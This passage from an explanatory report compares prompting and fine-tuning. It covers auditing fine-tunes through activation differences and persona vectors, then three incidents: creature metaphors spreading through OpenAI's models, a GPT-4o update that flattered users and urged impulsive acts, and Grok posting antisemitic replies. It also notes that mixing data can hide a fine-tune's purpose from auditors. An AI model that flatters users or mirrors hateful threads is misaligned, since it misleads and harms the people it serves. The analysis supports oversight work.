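An auditor therefore can't assume that a meaningless string in a prompt has no effect. But such strings are easy to spot, and when the researchers penalized unnatural text, the twins matched the originals' effects less closely. Readable text can be harder to judge. GEPA's deliberately bad prompt, for example, contained harmless-looking trivia about honey and the Nile.

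### Reading a fine-tune from its activations

A weight change has no words to read, but someone who holds the weights can measure what it does inside the network. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed a way to work out what a model was fine-tuned on without seeing the training data:

1. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning.
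2. Record the middle layer's activation vectors for the first five tokens of each text.
3. Subtract the base model's vectors from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all the texts. This gives one vector for each of the five positions.
4. Translate each vector into words, by inserting it into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a token and seeing which tokens it predicts.
5. Add an enlarged copy of each vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, and see what it writes about.

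Both models read the same text, so the subtraction removes most of what the text contributes. In a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the remaining vector translated into words such as "stocks" and "investing". When the researchers added it to the activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

They then gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to describe the fine-tuning. GPT-5 could test its ideas by sending up to five prompts to both models, and another model graded its descriptions from 1 to 5. GPT-5 identified at least the broad subject, or an equivalent level of detail, for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. Without the activation results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. It was less successful with details, and its descriptions got a grade of 4 or more for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% without the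 activation results.

Minder and colleagues think these traces are a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always representing baking, even before it has processed the question. When the researchers removed the difference vector from three models, all three got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

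This explanation also suggests when the method will fail. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly reduced the traces. With equal numbers of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify even the subject of the fine-tuning. Broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. The method should therefore work best on something like the lamp shop's adapter, which was trained only on support conversations, and worst on a model maker's own instruction training. A developer who wanted to hide the purpose of a fine-tune could mix in other data, though this noticeably weakened what the training taught in one of the three models tested.

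The translated words also leave out a lot. Finding "refund" in the lamp shop's adapter would show that the training data was about refunds, but not whether the assistant promises or refuses them.

### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, start from a trait the developer already has in mind. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, explains that an automated process can extract a vector from only a description of the trait. The process collects the model's activations for answers that show the trait and answers that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations.

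Suppose each activation consisted of only two numbers. If warm replies average (3, 1) and cold replies average (1, 1), the vector for warmth is (2, 0), so the first number measures warmth. The developer can watch that number while the model runs, or subtract some of the vector to make the model less warm. The book suggests using subtraction to correct unwanted changes in character after fine-tuning.

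The shop can use the same measurement before training to predict how the assistant might change. If the model's own replies to the shop's customers average 1.8 on the first number and the staff's replies average 2.6, training on the staff's replies should make the assistant warmer. If the staff's replies averaged 1.2, training on them should make it colder. The shop could also score each conversation separately and look at the most extreme ones before deciding whether to train on them.

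The prediction covers only traits that somebody thought to measure. A vector for warmth would not show that the assistant is also learning to promise same-day replies. The vector can also pick up other differences between the two groups. If the warm replies are longer, it will partly measure length. Trait scores can also be misleading on their own. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) lists a sample output that scored 90.9 for evil but only 18.8 for coherence, which suggests a malfunctioning model more than an evil one.

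OpenAI's emergent misalignment experiments on GPT-4o support the general idea. They are stronger evidence than a correlation between a vector and a trait, because the researchers changed an activation pattern and the model's behaviour changed as a result.

### Auditing the lamp shop's assistant

If the prompted assistant starts promising same-day replies, the shop can look for a line that might have caused it, delete the line and test again. If no line mentions reply times, reading the prompt further won't help much, because the behavior may come from the model's earlier training or from a phrase that seems unrelated.

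A fine-tuned assistant has no such line to delete, but its training examples are as readable as a prompt. The shop could search its 3,000 conversations for "write to you today", correct the matches and retrain the model. This takes longer than editing a prompt, and reading the examples has the same weakness as reading a prompt. The insecure-code experiments showed that training can have harmful effects well beyond the subject of the examples.

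A developer with the weights could also measure how a system prompt changes a model's activations, by running the model with and without the prompt and subtracting, as with a fine-tune. In practice, whether developers hold the weights matters more than whether they use a prompt or a fine-tune, because those who rent a closed model can't see its activations.

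## Deployed systems: three incidents and a survey of developers

OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, hold the weights of the models they sell, so they can change both the training and the prompts. Both companies have made changes that went wrong in public and have published explanations. Two incidents at OpenAI came from training, and one at xAI came from a prompt. Outsiders can check only small parts of these explanations.

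### Creature metaphors

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit came largely from training for one optional personality.

Users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, could choose a "Nerdy" personality with its own system prompt, in which OpenAI told the model to be playful, undercut pretension and enjoy the strangeness of the world. OpenAI also trained its models to adopt the personality, using reinforcement learning that rewarded answers in the right style. The reward happened to be higher for answers with creature metaphors, although the part of the prompt that OpenAI published does not mention creatures.

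OpenAI first measured the habit after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so these figures don't show how many answers contained the words. The company did not find the rise alarming at the time.

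The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where it occurred. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest, though a third of them still reached people who had not chosen that personality.

To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with these words higher. OpenAI then tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with the prompt.

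The same proportional increase can add very different amounts. Suppose goblins appeared 78 times in every 1,000 Nerdy answers and once in every 1,000 others, and both rates doubled. There are 39,000 other answers for every 1,000 Nerdy ones, so the doubling would add 78 mentions among the Nerdy answers and 39 among the rest. Someone who never used the Nerdy personality would rarely notice a change, but the total would still be large.

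OpenAI trains new models partly on earlier models' answers, which could then pass the habit on. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. This accidental spillover in a product resembles what laboratory experiments had produced on purpose. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. It does not report retraining the same model without the reward, which would be a firmer test.

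OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had by then removed the reward and begun filtering creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5's training had started before anyone found the cause. The filtering also took some judgement, because raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were justified.

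For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI resorted to a prompt instruction not to mention the creatures. For users who wanted them back, it also published a command that deletes every line mentioning goblins from Codex's instructions. The instruction only suppresses the habit, which is still in the weights, and OpenAI gives no figure for how well this works.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had made a training mistake that users noticed within days. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how the chatbot began to praise virtually any idea its users had. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI did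 not publish a measurement of how much any of this had increased.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

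A calculation with invented numbers shows how that can happen. In it, the total reward is a weighted average of the main reward and the reward from the buttons.

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Reward from the buttons | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total with 20% of the weight on the buttons | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total with 40% of the weight on the buttons | 0.68 | 0.72 |

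The flattering answer scores higher once the buttons have more than a third of the weight. If two separate changes each shifted 20% of the weight towards users' approval, testing either one alone would reveal no problem, but with both in place, training would start to make flattery more probable.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, including some of behaviour. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured flattery. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new model. Such tests counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so this one partly repeated the bias in the training.

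Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the numbers were good, and later called this the wrong decision. Its Model Spec discourages flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had trained and deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted.

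OpenAI watched the reactions for two days and by Sunday, April 27, had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users got the old model back first, and paying users got it later on April 29.

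The change of prompt makes the episode harder to interpret. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback, and pointed to differences that might have caused the flattery, but OpenAI blames the training. OpenAI does not say how much flattery remained between Sunday night and the rollback, so nobody outside the company can tell how far a prompt alone could have solved the problem.

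In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. That figure is the most useful guide to the update's reach, though many of those people would not have used the chatbot during the few days in question. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery before each release and to treat personality problems as a reason to hold a model back.

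### Leftover instructions in Grok

xAI's chatbot, Grok, replies in public on the social network X when a user tags it in a post. On July 8, 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Nazism, in some cases without any request for them. Four days later xAI published an explanation. In xAI's statement, which the website *Groks instructies* reposted, the company says that the language model itself had not changed. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to other software had added a set of old instructions to the text that Grok received.

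The set had eleven instructions, and most look harmless. One even resembles the lamp shop's rule about refunds, since it forbade Grok to promise users that it would take any action. To find the ones responsible, xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes. It blamed three lines:

- one describing Grok as blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
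- one telling it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply;
- one telling it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

By xAI's account, the lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its other values and reinforce the views users had already expressed in the thread. If earlier posts were hateful, the replies tended to be hateful too. The instruction to match a user's tone would probably be harmless in a thread about baseball, so a test on ordinary posts could easily miss the problem. xAI did not publish its ablation results, and it is unclear whether any of the three lines would have caused the behavior alone.

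The incident is evidence that the combined effect of instructions is hard to predict, and that a prompt can quickly change what the public sees. It does not show the kind of prompt sensitivity found in the rewording experiments, because the added lines asked for different behaviour. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and switched Grok's replies off at about 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. It then deleted the instructions and simulated the threads that had caused trouble to confirm that the replies were now acceptable.

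xAI had also edited Grok's public system prompt over the preceding weekend, which complicates the company's account. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the edit added instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On the morning of July 8, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) covered users' complaints about the edit. *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (NPR, 2025) reports that xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims the same day.

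Both changes came shortly before the offensive posts, so their timing can't show which was responsible. xAI's ablations could, but only xAI has seen them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* notes that the revised prompt still allowed politically incorrect claims if evidence supported them, which suggests that the company did not think that permission was the cause. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about offending people and did not find it. That is consistent with the claim that the line came from other software, but it also means that people who relied on the published prompts could not have known what instructions Grok was receiving.

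xAI had started publishing the prompts because of an earlier incident. In May 2025 Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects, and xAI said that somebody had changed its prompt without authorisation. The company promised that employees would no longer be able to modify the prompt without review. In February an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI reversed the change when users pointed it out. All three incidents happened within six months. A prompt is quick to edit, and that also makes it easy for one employee, or one forgotten piece of code, to change a public product.

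### Speed, reach and reversal

| | Creature metaphors | Flattery in GPT-4o | Grok's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company changed | A reward for one personality | Several parts of training, including a new reward | Instructions added to the prompt |
| How fast the behaviour appeared | Over several models and months | During a two-day release | Within hours |
| Reach | ChatGPT and Codex, mostly the Nerdy personality | ChatGPT, with 500 million weekly users | Public replies on X |
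| How the company detected it | Complaints and staff reports; it found the cause months later | User feedback and internal signals, within about two days of the full release | Bad replies the next morning |
| First response | Retired the personality; later added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex | Changed the system prompt | Switched off replies |
| Lasting fix | Removed the reward and filtered the data for later training | Restored the previous model in about 24 hours | Deleted the instructions |

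OpenAI used a prompt as a stopgap for both of its training problems, because a prompt takes effect without new training. But the GPT-4o case shows that a company can undo a change to the weights almost as quickly as a change to the prompt if it has kept the old weights. OpenAI could not do this for the creature metaphors, which had built up over several releases and entered the next model's training data. Reverting to a model without them would have meant giving up the improvements in the newer models.

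The lamp shop can easily guard against the simpler problem by keeping its previous adapter. The creature metaphors are also a reason for some caution about training the assistant on its own staff-approved drafts, although this method may otherwise help it keep its old skills. An employee who sees one charming goblin in a draft has no reason to reject it. The habit is visible only when somebody counts the word across hundreds of replies, which the shop should do before training on them.

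How quickly people noticed the behaviour depended heavily on how offensive it was. Grok's posts were shocking and public, so people noticed them within hours, while a single mention of a goblin bothered nobody. These incidents don't show that errors in prompts are generally easier to notice than errors in training, since a prompt that made Grok slightly less accurate about tax law might have stayed in place for months.

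The three incidents also can't be used to estimate how often either method fails. Companies usually explain failures only after the public has seen them, and no one knows how many prompt edits and training runs went well or failed unnoticed. Companies also have an interest in which explanation people believe. xAI blamed old code rather than the model itself, which was more convenient for the company than a fault in the model's training would have been, and reporters at the time had no way to tell which was the cause. The computer scientist Talia Ringer guessed that a fix would require retraining, according to *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, a news story carried by Value the Markets.

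### What developers of AI agents use

Most developers build on another company's model and don't have to change its weights. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked developers how they build AI agents. An agent here is a system in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, often using software tools. According to the abstract, 70% rely on prompting off-the-shelf models instead of changing the weights.

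The study has three samples. The 70% figure refers to 14 of the 20 teams that the researchers interviewed, but a reader might apply it to the 306 practitioners surveyed, whom the abstract also mentions.

| Sample | Size | Where Pan and colleagues use it |
|---|---|---|
| All valid survey responses | 306 | The appendix |
| Responses that reported a system in production or pilot use | 86 | The survey results in the main text |
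| Teams interviewed in depth | 20 | The case studies, including the 70% |

The abstract of *Measuring Agents in Production* on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, gives a sample of 86 practitioners with deployed systems, while another ICML listing of the same study, titled *Characterizing Agents in Production*, gives 306. The larger number includes people with prototypes, research projects or retired systems, and people who did not report their system's stage. The smaller number better describes the main survey results, but the 70% figure is not based on either sample.

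Even in a random sample, 14 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 48% to 85%, and this sample was not random. Pan and colleagues chose teams whose agents already had real users, and 15 of the 20 worked at large or well-established organisations. They recruited survey participants through professional networks and events, several of them connected with the University of California, Berkeley. They warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

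The interviews are more useful for the reasons teams gave for not fine-tuning. Teams described supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as difficult to implement and "brittle to model upgrades", the usual complaint about transfer. They also said that existing models could already do most of what they needed, and two teams said explicitly that this made fine-tuning unnecessary. Teams also did not want to add to their already heavy development and maintenance work.

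Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models or did not disclose what they used. Most of those who gave details chose the largest and most capable models available and considered the price negligible beside the pay of the doctors and senior engineers whom the agents assist. Most teams could also wait minutes for an answer. These conditions, unlike those Airbnb's classifier faced, favour a large model with a good prompt. However, one interviewed team with a high-volume workload in infrastructure maintenance ran a fine-tuned open model on its company's own GPUs to save money.

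Five teams used supervised fine-tuning, and one, in scientific research, used a model trained further with reinforcement learning. Customer support agents, for example, benefited from training on a company's products and policies. Three of the five teams considered fine-tuning essential, and the other two did it only for large clients whose needs justified the extra cost. Four of the five combined their fine-tuned models with off-the-shelf ones.

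The developers also had trouble moving prompts between models. Some teams kept an old model running beside a new one because their software and tests depended on the old model's particular behaviour, and switching suddenly could have made the results worse. A team that does no fine-tuning can therefore still find it hard to change models.

People still draft most prompts themselves. Of the developers surveyed about deployed agents, 34% reported fully manual prompts and 45% reported prompts that a person drafted and a language model then refined. Only 9% used an automatic optimiser, although such programs have done well in published comparisons. Among the 33 people who answered the question on prompt length, just over half reported prompts shorter than 500 tokens, and only four (12%) reported prompts longer than 10,000.

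Pan and colleagues suspect that teams prefer handwritten prompts because they can understand and control them and fix them quickly. "Understanding" here probably means only that a team can change a line and see what happens.

The study cannot show that the 14 teams were right not to change their models' weights. Pan and colleagues did not compare versions of the same agent built with and without such changes, and three quarters of the teams evaluated their agents without a formal benchmark. The researchers also looked for successful systems, so teams that tried prompting, failed and gave up would be missing. The answers date from 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Better models since then, and the end of OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning, have probably made prompting more common among developers like these.

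### Andrew Ng's estimate

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, gives a similar number in an undated letter, *When to Fine-Tune — and When Not To*. He estimates that "perhaps 75%" of the teams he sees using fine-tuning could get good results with simpler techniques. He knows of no better way than fine-tuning for the other 25% to reach their goal. This is his opinion, based on the companies he comes across, and he describes no count or test behind it.

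Ng's 75% is his estimate of how many teams that fine-tune could manage without it, while the 70% from Pan and colleagues' interviews is the share of teams that don't fine-tune. If Ng's estimate held for the six interviewed teams with specially trained models, four or five of them could have managed without those models. Three of the six called fine-tuning essential, so they would presumably disagree.

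He objects to fine-tuning mainly because it adds work. A team has to collect data, arrange the training and then find a way to run the new model. He considers the training quite affordable, especially for small models, and has seen good results with 100 examples or fewer. He also finds that teams sometimes fine-tune a model to teach it facts when they could use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents and puts them in the prompt.

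Several of the cases where Ng does favour fine-tuning resemble the lamp shop. One is a support chatbot that has to issue refunds through the company's software. If careful prompting gets the right action 95% of the time and the business needs 99%, he thinks training on past conversations may close the gap. For a shop with 200 such requests a day, that would cut errors from ten a day to two. Another is a decision that has no clear written rule and that even a new employee would need many examples to learn, such as whether to refund a frustrated customer or call a manager.

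Ng also recommends fine-tuning for a personal writing style. His team fine-tuned a model to sound like him because his habits of speech were too numerous and too hard to describe in a prompt. The lamp shop asks only for brief, warm replies, which a prompt can probably produce. If the owner wanted every reply to sound like her own letters, Ng would advise fine-tuning the model on those letters.
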